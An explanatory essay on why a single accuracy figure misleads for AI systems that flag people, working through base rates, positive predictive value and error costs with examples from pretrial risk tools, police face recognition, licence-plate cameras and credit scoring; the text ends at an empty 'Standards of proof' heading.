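# What an aggregate accuracy figure hides when an AI system flags people

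## What it means to flag a person and what accuracy counts

Banks, welfare agencies, online platforms, police forces and armed forces all use software to pick out the few people in a large group who seem to need a closer look or action. A flag is the output that singles out a person, account, post or vehicle. Organisations that sell or run flagging systems tend to describe their quality with one headline figure, which they usually call accuracy. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged and unflagged, that the system classifies correctly, but many headline figures measure something else. Even a figure that does measure accuracy is of very little help to an official dealing with one flagged person.

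Lenders score applicants on how likely they are to miss repayments, and refuse credit or charge more to those who score badly. Welfare agencies score benefit claims to choose which to investigate for fraud. Online platforms scan posts and messages for material that breaks the law or their own rules, then remove it or pass it to a moderator. Armed forces use software to search surveillance data for people, vehicles and buildings that may be military targets.

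### From data to a flag

The steps are much the same in all these fields. A model converts data about a person into a score, which is higher the more strongly the data point to the property the operator is looking for. The operator sets a threshold in advance, and the system flags everyone whose score reaches it. A person or another program then acts on the flag.

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a public page about a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026, describes one such system. Cameras on or near a marked police vehicle detect the faces of passers-by. Software turns each face into a numerical template, compares it with pictures on a list of people the police are looking for, and triggers an alert if the similarity score is above the threshold. An officer then decides whether to approach the passer-by. This officer is the reviewer, the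 person who confirms or rejects a flag before anyone acts on it. The alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

An operator turns a system's scores into flags by setting a threshold, and the error rates depend heavily on where it is set. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test for British police in which 401 recruits walked past cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory ran the footage against some 180,000 custody photographs, once with the recruits' own pictures added to the list and once without. At a threshold of 45, the software recognised 93.8% of the passes by people on the list and raised a false alert on 1.20% of the passes by people who were not. At 55, the two figures were 89.3% and 0.17%. At 63, there were no false alerts, but the software recognised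 only 83.1% of the passes by people on the list, so the best setting depends on how much harm a missed match does compared with a false alert.

Flags also differ in what would make them correct. Some predict a future event. American courts use risk assessment tools on more than a million defendants a year, and a "high risk" flag is a forecast of what the defendant will do if released. Nobody can check the forecast when it is made, and nobody can ever check it if the judge detains the defendant. Other flags concern a present fact, such as whether a benefit claim is false or a message contains illegal material. Establishing that fact may take an investigator weeks, and people may disagree about what counts. A third group of flags identifies people, for example by matching a face to a photograph. An officer can often check the match by asking for a name and a document, but a correct match shows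 only that the person is on the list, not whether they should be. Credit scoring is prediction, welfare fraud screening and content moderation are mostly detection, and military targeting can combine detection with matching.

### The four outcomes

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the property it is looking for. That 1% is the base rate. The system flags 90% of those 1,000 people and, by mistake, 5% of the other 99,000. Every person falls into one of four cells.

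| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 4,950 (false positives) | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The system is right about the 900 and the 94,050, which makes 94,950 people out of 100,000, an accuracy of 94.95%. A program that flags nobody would be wrong about the 1,000 people with the property and right about everyone else, so its accuracy would be 99%. Google uses the same case in its teaching material for developers and calls such a model useless despite its score. Flagging everything can also score well when most cases have the property. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox where 90% of incoming messages are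 spam. A filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate, but it lets no genuine email through.

The table shows why. Of the 94,950 correct classifications, 94,050, or 99%, are of people who lack the property and whom the system did not flag. Most of them were probably easy to classify. A vendor can therefore quote 94.95% accuracy for a system whose flags are mostly wrong. A manager who compared the two programs on accuracy alone would reject the one that finds 900 of the 1,000 people and keep the one that finds none.

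### Which measure suits which question

Dividing the cells in other ways gives the other common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question | Who typically asks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94,950 ÷ 100,000 | 94.95% | What share of all classifications is right? | Vendor |
| Sensitivity, or recall | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% | What share of the people we want do we find? | Manager |
| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% | What share of them do we miss? | Manager |
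| False positive rate | 4,950 ÷ 99,000 | 5% | If I lack the property, how likely is a flag? | Anyone about to go through the screening |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | 900 ÷ 5,850 | 15.4% | Now that there is a flag, how likely is it to be right? | Reviewer, flagged person |
| AUC | Needs the scores themselves | Between 85.5% and 99.5% | How well do the scores rank people? | Vendor, developer |

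The reviewer sees only the top row of the outcome table. Of the 5,850 people who reach the reviewer, 900 have the property, fewer than one in six. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a study of the tools used on American defendants, describes PPV as the answer to the question judges most naturally care about. A flagged person who wants to contest the decision cares about the same question. PPV also depends heavily on the base rate. For the imaginary essay detector in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), PPV rises from about 16% to 95% when the share of machine-written essays rises from 1% to 50%.

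People often confuse PPV with the false positive rate, because both concern flags on the wrong people. In the running example, 5% of the people without the property are flagged, but 84.6% of the flags are wrong. People might call either number "the false positives". *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on the screening of air passengers' records, warns that the term is ambiguous and leads to misunderstandings between the parties involved.

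The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC depends on all possible thresholds, so a table for one threshold can only give a range for it. If we randomly pick one of the 1,000 people with the property and one of the 99,000 without it, there is an 85.5% chance (0.90 × 0.95) that the first is above the threshold and the second below, which means they are ranked correctly. There is a 0.5% chance (0.10 × 0.05) of the reverse, which means they are ranked incorrectly. In the remaining 14% of cases, both are on the same side of the threshold, and the table doesn't show which scored higher. The AUC must therefore be between 85.5% and 99.5%.

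That makes AUC useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a poor guide to whether any particular flag is right. *The Misuse of AUC* (2023) reports that practitioners nevertheless commonly use it to defend models for high-impact risk assessment. Pollanen finds that the major validation studies of pretrial tools typically report AUC and rarely report PPV at the thresholds in use.

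The College of Policing's *Appendix 1* (2025), written for British police forces that are testing AI tools, recommends precision and recall, which are more useful than accuracy, for most tools that predict or classify. It also combines the two into one score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the running example this score is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a very different impression from the accuracy of 94.95%. Like accuracy, though, the score is a single number that doesn't show which kind of error lowered it.

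### What "90% accurate" can mean

In public statements the phrase has at least four meanings, and they have very different consequences for the 100,000 people in the example.

It may mean accuracy in the strict sense. A system that is right about 90% of the 100,000 people is wrong about 10,000. Only 1,000 people have the property, so at most 1,000 of the errors can be misses, and at least 9,000 must be people wrongly flagged. Even if the system found all 1,000, only one flag in eleven would be right. Accuracy also depends on who is in the test. If the developer had tested the system in the running example on equal numbers of people with and without the property, it would have scored 92.5%. Eric Siegel, a former computer science professor, complains in Scientific American's *The Media’s Coverage of AI is Bogus* that researchers quote figures from such evenly split tests for things that are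 rare.

An accuracy figure may mean sensitivity. Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*, a trade report on an earlier test of the software that London's Metropolitan Police uses, put "correct matches" at 89%. This is the share of people on the watchlist whom the software recognised when they walked past, and it would stay the same however many strangers the software also flagged. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of alerts that were correct. The report helpfully printed the false positive rate, 0.017%, beside the 89% figure.

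Accuracy may mean positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, uses this measure and cites a study that the Metropolitan Police commissioned, in which 8 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were accurate, or 36%. The police prefer to divide errors by everyone who passes the camera. The Metropolitan Police spoke of "exceptional accuracy" after a pilot in Croydon in which more than 470,000 people walked past and the system gave one false alert.

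The choice of denominator matters a great deal even when the error rate is low with either one. The Western Australian Police Force scanned 1,380,882 faces, received 292 alerts and found 9 of them incorrect. It published the error as 0.00065%, which is 9 divided by the number of faces. Divided by the number of alerts, the error is 3.1%. That is still a good result, since about 97% of the alerts were right, but it is nearly five thousand times the published figure. An officer responding to an alert needs the 3.1% figure. Neither percentage measures how many people on the list walked past without an alert. The police immediately delete the data on unmatched faces to protect privacy, so nobody can count those misses later.

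Lastly, accuracy may mean AUC. Siegel's main example is a Stanford study that announced 91% accuracy in telling gay men from straight men by their photographs. Given a pair of men, one gay and one not, the model could pick out the gay man 91% of the time. The study estimates that about 7% of men are gay. Siegel calculates that if the model were tuned to find two thirds of gay men, it would be wrong about more than half of the men it classed as gay.

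Sometimes it is hard to tell which meaning applies. The University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* reports "about 90% accuracy" for a model that forecasts crimes in city squares roughly 1,000 feet across and does not score individuals. The preprint behind the announcement, *Precise Event-level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals Signature of Enforcement Bias* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues, 2021), gives about 90% as the average AUC, but it also reports a classification accuracy above 90%. A European Commission infographic (2023) on finding child sexual abuse material and grooming online puts the accuracy of existing technologies at up to 99.9%, which could fit any of the four meanings. The Commission has also cited 88% for a Microsoft tool that detects grooming. Microsoft advised against relying on that figure in policy debates because it came from a single English-language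 technique trained on a small set of known cases, according to CRIN's *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*.

### The label

All these measures depend on labels, the answers someone has recorded as right for each case. Developers train a system on some labelled cases and evaluators test it on other labelled cases, so "correct" always means "in agreement with the label".

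The labels in the National Physical Laboratory test were about as reliable as labels can be, because each recruit wore a numbered badge that staff scanned at every walk. Few fields can label people or content this reliably. Whether a post is offensive is partly a matter of opinion, and the ICO warns that a system may seem highly accurate when it only reproduces the average view of the people who labelled the test data. For American defendants, the label for violent reoffending is a new arrest, which Pollanen notes may reflect both how people behave and how closely the police watch them. Someone who commits an offence but escapes arrest is recorded as not having reoffended, so if the tool flagged that person, the evaluator counts a false positive.

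The running example shows how far this can shift the results. Suppose the agency investigates all 4,950 false positives and finds that 500 of them had the property after all. The PPV rises from 15.4% to 23.9%, although the scores and the threshold haven't changed. Sensitivity also rises, from 90% to 93.3%, but only because the investigators looked solely among the flagged. If they had also investigated the 94,150 people without a flag, they might have found more cases, and sensitivity could have fallen well below 90%.

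## Base rates and the share of flags that are correct

The share of a system's flags that are correct, called its positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the base rate as well as on the system. With the same software and threshold, most flags can be correct in one population and nearly all of them wrong in another.

### Calculating PPV

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives PPV from the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. As a share of everyone screened, correct flags equal the sensitivity times the base rate. Wrong flags equal the false positive rate times the proportion of people who lack the property. PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

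PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

In the running example, the system correctly flags 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the people screened and wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The share of flags that are correct is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15.4%.

The calculation is easier with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. At a 1% base rate, the odds that a person has the property are 1 to 99 before the system's result is known. These prior odds are then multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The system flags 90% of people with the property and 5% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 18, meaning a flag is 18 times as likely for someone with the property. The odds after a flag are therefore 18 to 99, or 2 to 11.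 There are two correct flags for every 11 wrong ones, so the share of flags that are correct is 2 out of 13, again 15.4%.

The table applies the same system to three populations of 100,000.

| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after a flag | Correct flags | Wrong flags | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 94.95% |
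| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 18 to 999 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 94.995% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises slightly while the share of flags that are correct becomes very small. The system correctly classifies 95% of people without the property and 90% of people with it, so its accuracy rises as people with the property become rarer.

At the 1% base rate, catching all 1,000 of those people would raise PPV only from 15.4% to 16.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would raise it to 26.7%. Even a system that missed nobody would need a false positive rate of about 1% or lower for half its flags to be correct at that base rate.

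These calculations assume that the sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same when the population changes, which is often only roughly true. If an agency screened only claimants with irregular paperwork instead of all claimants, the base rate would rise. But the honest claimants in this smaller group would look more like fraudsters, so the false positive rate would probably rise too.

### How strong a tool has to be when violence is rare

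Pollanen turns the formula round and asks how high the likelihood ratio must be to reach a given PPV:

likelihood ratio ≥ [target PPV ÷ (1 − target PPV)] × [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate]

The bound holds for any method of flagging people, whether a points score, a neural network or a judge's impression. The required ratios rise steeply as the base rate falls.

| Target PPV | Base rate 1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
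|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 50% | 99 | 49 | 32.3 | 19 | 9 |
| 75% | 297 | 147 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| 90% | 891 | 441 | 291 | 171 | 81 |

Pollanen applies the bound to the tools that help American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In most places, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their case ends. In New York City, the figure is often below 2%. At a 3% base rate, a "high risk of violence" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

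Most of the evidence for that estimate is indirect, because validation studies seldom publish the figures needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a statewide study of the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, found 0.64 to 0.66. At the thresholds courts use, a tool with an AUC of about 0.70 generally has a likelihood ratio below 5. A much higher threshold could raise the ratio, but the tool would then flag very few people and miss most of those who later commit violence.

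The direct evidence comes from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the tool's scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among 4,743 people, the "high risk" flag had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate was 17.3%, and 47% of the flags were correct. These figures give the flag an accuracy of about 82%, slightly lower than if it had flagged nobody.

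The Broward base rate is high because the data cover a broader set of outcomes than violent felony arrests before trial. Keeping the ratio at 4.3, Pollanen projects a PPV of 18% at a 5% base rate, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. These projections are approximate because a tool might separate people somewhat better or worse on the narrower outcome. Still, at a 3% base rate, the ratio would have to be more than seven times as high for half the flags to be correct.

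Pollanen chose 50% because it matches the "more likely than not" standard of proof in American civil cases, and does not claim that the law requires it for detention. Federal bail law sets a stricter standard for finding a defendant dangerous, "clear and convincing evidence", which federal judges in one survey put at about 75% on average. A tool with a ratio of 4 at a 3% base rate has a PPV of 11%, so courts would have to detain nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence, assuming detention prevents it.

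Developers often respond to disappointing results by recalibrating the tool, which means rescaling its scores so that the stated probabilities match the observed rates. Suppose a tool gives its top group a 40% chance of violence, but only 12% of them turn out to be violent. Recalibration would correct the 40% to 12%, which may well change a judge's mind. But rescaling keeps people in the same order, so if the threshold is rescaled too, the tool flags the same people and its sensitivity, false positive rate and likelihood ratio stay the same. To raise the ratio, developers need information that better separates people who will be violent from those who won't, and Pollanen doubts that criminal records will yield much more of it. The best achievable ratio may also be lower for groups that police watch more closely.

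AUC does not reveal the problem because it measures only how well the scores rank people, which doesn't depend on the base rate. By Pollanen's approximate figures, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could have a PPV of 70% when half the people have the property and 10% when 3% do. Evaluators can make a tool look more useful by testing how well it predicts arrests of any kind, which have a base rate of 20% to 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 25%, 57% of flags would be correct.

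### The people whom judges detain

All these base rates come from defendants whom judges released, and nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the base rate among all defendants is higher than the recorded rates, and a tool needs a lower ratio than the table shows. Pollanen considers this the strongest objection to the analysis.

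Part of Pollanen's reply is that a judge needs to know how likely violence is if the defendant goes free, and the outcomes of released people measure this. This does not fully answer the objection, because courts also score people they later detain. Pollanen accepts that released defendants are probably less dangerous than those who are detained and says this makes the analysis conservative. It has the opposite effect, because if the true base rate is higher, the analysis overstates how strong a tool must be.

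The reply about the size of the effect is more convincing. A study that compared similar defendants who happened to come before stricter or more lenient judges found that releasing more of them raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Pollanen notes that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the required ratio only from 32 to about 16. But the study measured borderline cases, so it provides little evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain.

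With a likelihood ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range, half the flags are correct once the base rate reaches 14%. By a rough calculation, if courts detained a third of all defendants and 3% of those released were violent, about 37% of the detained defendants would have to be violent on release to bring the overall rate up to 14%. A court that detains only a few very dangerous people could have a rate that high among them, but it would be detaining far fewer than a third of defendants, so the required percentage would be even higher.

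Pollanen also argues that if detained people really are far more dangerous, judges can already recognise them without the tool. And if the tool does poorly on released people, whose outcomes we can check, there is little reason to trust it on detained people, whose outcomes we can't. The first point is weaker than it looks, because many judges see the score before they decide, and some of their success may be due to it.

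### Screening more people on more attributes

The number of false positives grows in proportion to the number of people screened. If the share of people with the property stays the same, so does PPV, because correct flags grow at the same rate. But often the number of people sought is fixed, as when police are looking for a few suspects. Searching more people then mostly adds innocent ones, which lowers the base rate and therefore PPV.

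The number of attributes matters even more. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having been near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. If the system instead flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the chance rises to 0.0226%, because there are roughly 7 × 10³² ways to choose the 15. In a city of a million innocent people, that would produce about 226 false alerts.

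If the city also contained ten real suspects and the system found them all, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. In a country of ten million with the same ten suspects, the figure would be below 0.5%. Pollanen defines a critical population size, around which the first false alert is expected. With these numbers, it is about 4,400 people.

Adding data produces more false alerts if the operator doesn't raise the threshold. With 2,000 attributes, an innocent person matches ten on average, and the million innocent people produce more than 80,000 false alerts. Pollanen argues that every system with a fixed threshold and exponentially growing data will eventually fail this way. In one example, a border system starts with 100 attributes, increases that number by 50% a year and flags anyone with five matches. After about four years, innocent travellers average five matches each.

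Pollanen's further claim that no threshold adjustment can prevent failure beyond a certain scale is too strong. In the model, raising the threshold from 15 to 30 when the number of attributes doubles would reduce false alerts to about one in four million people. The model covers only innocent people, so it can't be used to estimate how many real suspects the higher threshold would miss.

Real attributes also tend to be correlated. Someone who lives on a high-crime street may match dozens of location attributes. Correlation leaves the average number of matches unchanged but makes very high counts more common, so calculations that treat the attributes as independent usually underestimate the number of false alerts at a high threshold.

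### Licence plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras to read the licence plates of passing cars. The software compares each plate with a "hotlist" of stolen vehicles and vehicles linked to serious crimes, and alerts the police if it finds a match. The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct matches, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 29%.

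Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that Flock has at various times claimed to be between 93% and 99% accurate. According to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), the company says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of characters in optimal conditions. If errors on different characters are independent, a camera that reads 96% of characters correctly will read all seven characters of a standard California plate correctly only 75% of the time.

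Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong number usually isn't on the hotlist. But cameras scan so many ordinary cars for each wanted one that rare false matches can easily outnumber real ones. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that the company's network scans about 20 billion vehicles a month across about 6,000 communities, an average of about 3.3 million scans per community. If Roseville's cameras made only a tenth as many scans as that average, the 1,011 false alerts would be about one in every 8,000 scans, and 71% of the alerts would still be wrong.

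Flock blames an unusual installation. To avoid photographing drivers' faces, Roseville films cars only from behind, and the company says the cameras are older models, mounted higher and further from the road than it recommends. These are plausible reasons for more misreads, so rarity is only part of the explanation for the 71%. For the same reasons, Roseville could learn little about how its own cameras would perform from a figure for optimal conditions. Flock says performance has since improved significantly, but the police dispute this.

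Even the 29% may be too high, because it counts an alert as correct if the plate matches the hotlist, and the hotlist can be wrong. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports an audit that found Los Angeles police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months after plate readers flagged their cars. Outdated or inaccurate records from other jurisdictions were a primary cause, according to TechSpot.

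### Faces in Western Australia

The Western Australian Police Force's live face recognition trial produced 283 correct alerts, or about one for every 4,900 faces scanned. On these numbers, people on the list were much rarer among passers-by than violent offenders are among released defendants, yet a far larger share of the alerts, 97%, was correct.

The difference is in the likelihood ratio. The system wrongly flagged about one face in 153,000. If it recognised at least two thirds of the listed people who walked past, its likelihood ratio was above 100,000, compared with between 2 and 6 for the pretrial tools. A face is much better evidence of who someone is than a criminal record is of what they will do next year. The system made few false flags even though it compared each face with many pictures. AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people* puts the list at 8,000 people,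 which would mean about 11 billion comparisons over the trial.

The police published an error rate of 0.00065% of faces. As the table shows, that rate alone is not enough to work out how many alerts were right. Only the table's first row describes what happened.

| Case, for 1,380,882 faces | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 283 | 9 | 0.00065% | 97% |
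| A tenth as many listed people | 28 | 9 | 0.00065% | 76% |
| A hundredth as many | 3 | 9 | 0.00065% | 24% |
| Trial numbers, higher error rate | 283 | 1,381 | 0.1% | 17% |

The base rate can vary a lot within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts, or about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial, they received one for every 4,200. If the show had the trial's average rate of false alerts per face scanned, one or two of its 15 alerts would be wrong. That is about 10%, compared with 3.1% for the whole trial.

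The 0.1% in the last row is the target Britain's Home Office set for a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, which Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, which led to two police interventions and no false alerts. A system that only just met the target would be expected to raise seven or eight false alerts. However, zero errors in 7,500 faces doesn't show that a system is good enough for a city, because that result is compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.04%, which would mean about 550 false alerts at the scale of the Australian trial.

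Essex Police in England have reported results similar to those in Western Australia. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) gives 61 alerts from 383,356 match attempts, with one alert wrong. The one error amounts to 0.00026% of attempts and 1.6% of alerts, although a second would have doubled both percentages. The police supplied the numbers in both places. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, complains that live trials have produced too little audited public data to be sure of the error rates.

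### When a flag only triggers a cheap check

A low PPV may not matter much if a flag leads only to a quick check. In Roseville, for example, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate on the hotlist, then asks the agency that listed the vehicle whether it is still wanted. Officers who find the car must read the plate themselves and confirm the number with the dispatcher before they stop it. No misread led to a stop or an arrest. The department received about two alerts a day, and staff checked between three and four alerts for each correct one, which seems a reasonable amount of work to find a stolen car.

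The number of checks needed to find one real case is 1 divided by PPV. In the running example it is 6.5 at a 1% base rate and about 56 at 0.1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a check takes and how it affects the person flagged. Looking at a photograph takes very little work and the driver never knows about it, while a fraud investigation can take weeks and may stop someone's benefits.

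A quick check can also become unmanageable when there are many flags. Flock Safety's *Oakland CA PD*, a page of usage figures for another California city, lists 92,964 hotlist hits in 30 days, about 3,100 a day. At one minute each, checking them would take more than 50 hours of work a day. According to a police report cited in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, officers left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because they lacked the resources to respond. Some cars that the cameras could have found therefore went unnoticed, and no measure of the software's performance would show why.

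The argument also depends on someone making the check before anyone gets hurt. California does not require the verification that Roseville's officers carry out. In February 2026, after a Flock camera misread a plate in Sherwood, Arkansas, officers detained an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American legal advocacy group, found at least 27 such cases since 2018 in media reports and court records. In these cases the traffic stop was in effect the check, and it was burdensome and harmful. Twenty-seven is a small number compared with the billions of scans, but many wrongful stops probably never reach the press or a court.

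### Testing more than once

A second test can raise PPV a lot. Suppose the agency in the running example gives its 5,850 flagged people another test with the same error rates, and acts only on those flagged by both. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the likelihood ratios multiply. The odds that a flagged person is a real case start at 1 to 99 before testing, then rise to 18 to 99 after the first test and 324 to 99 after the second. PPV rises from 15.4% to 76.6%. However, the second test misses some real cases, so the agency finds 810 of the 1,000 people it wants instead of 900.

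Independence here means that an innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. Often this is false, because whatever caused the first test's error also causes an error in the second. In the extreme case, running the same software on the same data again adds no information. If half the wrongly flagged people would be flagged again, the second test has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8 among people the first test flagged, and PPV rises to 25%.

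TechSpot reports that the cameras misread one Roseville driver's plate at least six times, always taking a 9 for an 8. Someone who treated those alerts as independent evidence would have been almost certain that the car was wanted. A dispatcher who looks at the picture can catch this mistake because people and software tend to misread different plates. But if the hotlist is outdated, someone has to call the agency that listed the car, because the picture won't reveal the error.

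Extra tests raise PPV only if the agency requires them to agree. If it acts on a flag from either of two independent tests, it will flag 99% of the people it is looking for, but the false positive rate almost doubles, to 9.75%, and PPV falls to 9.3%. The surveillance system with 1,000 attributes has a similar weakness, because each innocent person has many ways to reach 15 matches.

Judges deciding on pretrial release can't easily run a second test. They can't check a forecast of violence against the facts, as a dispatcher can check a license plate, and much of the information they can consult is in the same criminal record the tool used to calculate its score.

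## The unequal costs of the two kinds of error, worked through credit scoring

A lender deciding on a loan, like a judge deciding on pretrial release, acts on a forecast that nobody can check beforehand. But a lender can put a price on its mistakes, so credit scoring illustrates well how the two kinds of error trade off. A flag marks an applicant as a bad risk, and the lender refuses the loan. A false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower who defaults.

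### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 1,000 of them would default. A repaid loan earns the lender 500 and a default costs it 5,000. Two models each make 1,000 mistakes.

| | Good applicants refused | Defaulters approved | Accuracy | PPV | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict model | 900 | 100 | 90% | 50% | 3,550,000 profit |
| Lax model | 100 | 900 | 90% | 50% | 50,000 loss |

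Even PPV is the same for both models, at 50%. The strict model flags 1,800 people, 900 of them correctly, while the lax one flags 200, 100 of them correctly. The lender would much prefer the strict model, and a creditworthy applicant would prefer the lax one.

Real models differ in the same way, though less dramatically. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares eight standard classifiers on lending data. A simple probabilistic model has an accuracy of 80.4% and a small neural network 80.3%. Their precision and recall imply that, of every 1,000 clients, the probabilistic model wrongly flags about 25 and misses about 171 it should have flagged, while the neural network wrongly flags about 50 and misses about 147. The neural network wrongly flags twice as many clients, which the accuracy figures don't show.

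These counts assume that default is the positive class, which fits the 22% of clients in that class. The accompanying text reverses the terms, so a false positive there is a bad client who gets a loan. Readers of credit studies need to check which meaning applies. *CredWise* (2026) reports 16,342 false positives and 3,118 false negatives for a model tested on data from 2018, and swapping the meanings would make a strict model look lax.

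### The threshold that minimises cost

Let p be the probability that an applicant will default, C_FP the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, and C_FN the cost of lending to someone who defaults. If the lender refuses, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it approves, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Refusing is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

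*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. In the loan example, C_FP is the 500 of lost profit and C_FN is 5,000, so the lender should refuse anyone whose probability of default is at least 500 ÷ 5,500, or 9.1%. Of 11 applicants at exactly that risk, ten would repay and earn the lender 5,000 in total, and one would default and lose it 5,000. The lender would break even on these loans, so it loses nothing by refusing all 11 applicants, although ten would have repaid. The proportion who would repay is lower among riskier applicants, but even at a 30% risk of default it is seven in ten.

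Accuracy counts both errors equally, so maximising it means using a threshold of 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning methods are designed to maximise accuracy and so use this threshold implicitly. A lender using it would approve an applicant with a 40% risk of default and lose 1,700 on average.

The right threshold can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. By the same reasoning, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%. The bank would therefore be right to block many large payments that are almost certainly legitimate.

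The costs of lending errors are easy to miscount. A well-known set of German credit data comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusals should be equal. The table still gives the right threshold for refusing a loan, a one-in-six chance of default. But because it counts a missed profit as a cost and doesn't count an earned profit as a gain, it can mislead anyone who compares totals for different groups of customers.

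The rule also depends on predicted probabilities that match actual default rates. If a model predicts that 12% of a group of applicants will default when only 6% would, the lender refuses a profitable group.

### Counting the applicant's loss

The lender's 500 leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, who may have to borrow at a higher rate or go without a car they need for work. Default can also harm the borrower, through debt collection and a damaged credit record. The table adds invented values for these harms to the lender's losses.

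| Losses counted | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's only | 500 | 5,000 | 9.1% |
| Plus 1,000 for each good applicant refused | 1,500 | 5,000 | 23.1% |
| Plus 2,000 for each borrower who defaults | 1,500 | 7,000 | 17.6% |
| Lender's, plus 4,500 for each good applicant refused | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

With the values in the third row, the lender saves money by refusing applicants whose risk is between 9.1% and 17.6%, but lender and applicants together would be better off if it lent to them. A lender has little reason to raise its threshold, because it doesn't bear the applicants' losses. In this example, accuracy gives the two errors the right weights only if a wrongful refusal costs the applicant 4,500, nine times what it costs the lender.

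### Standards of proof

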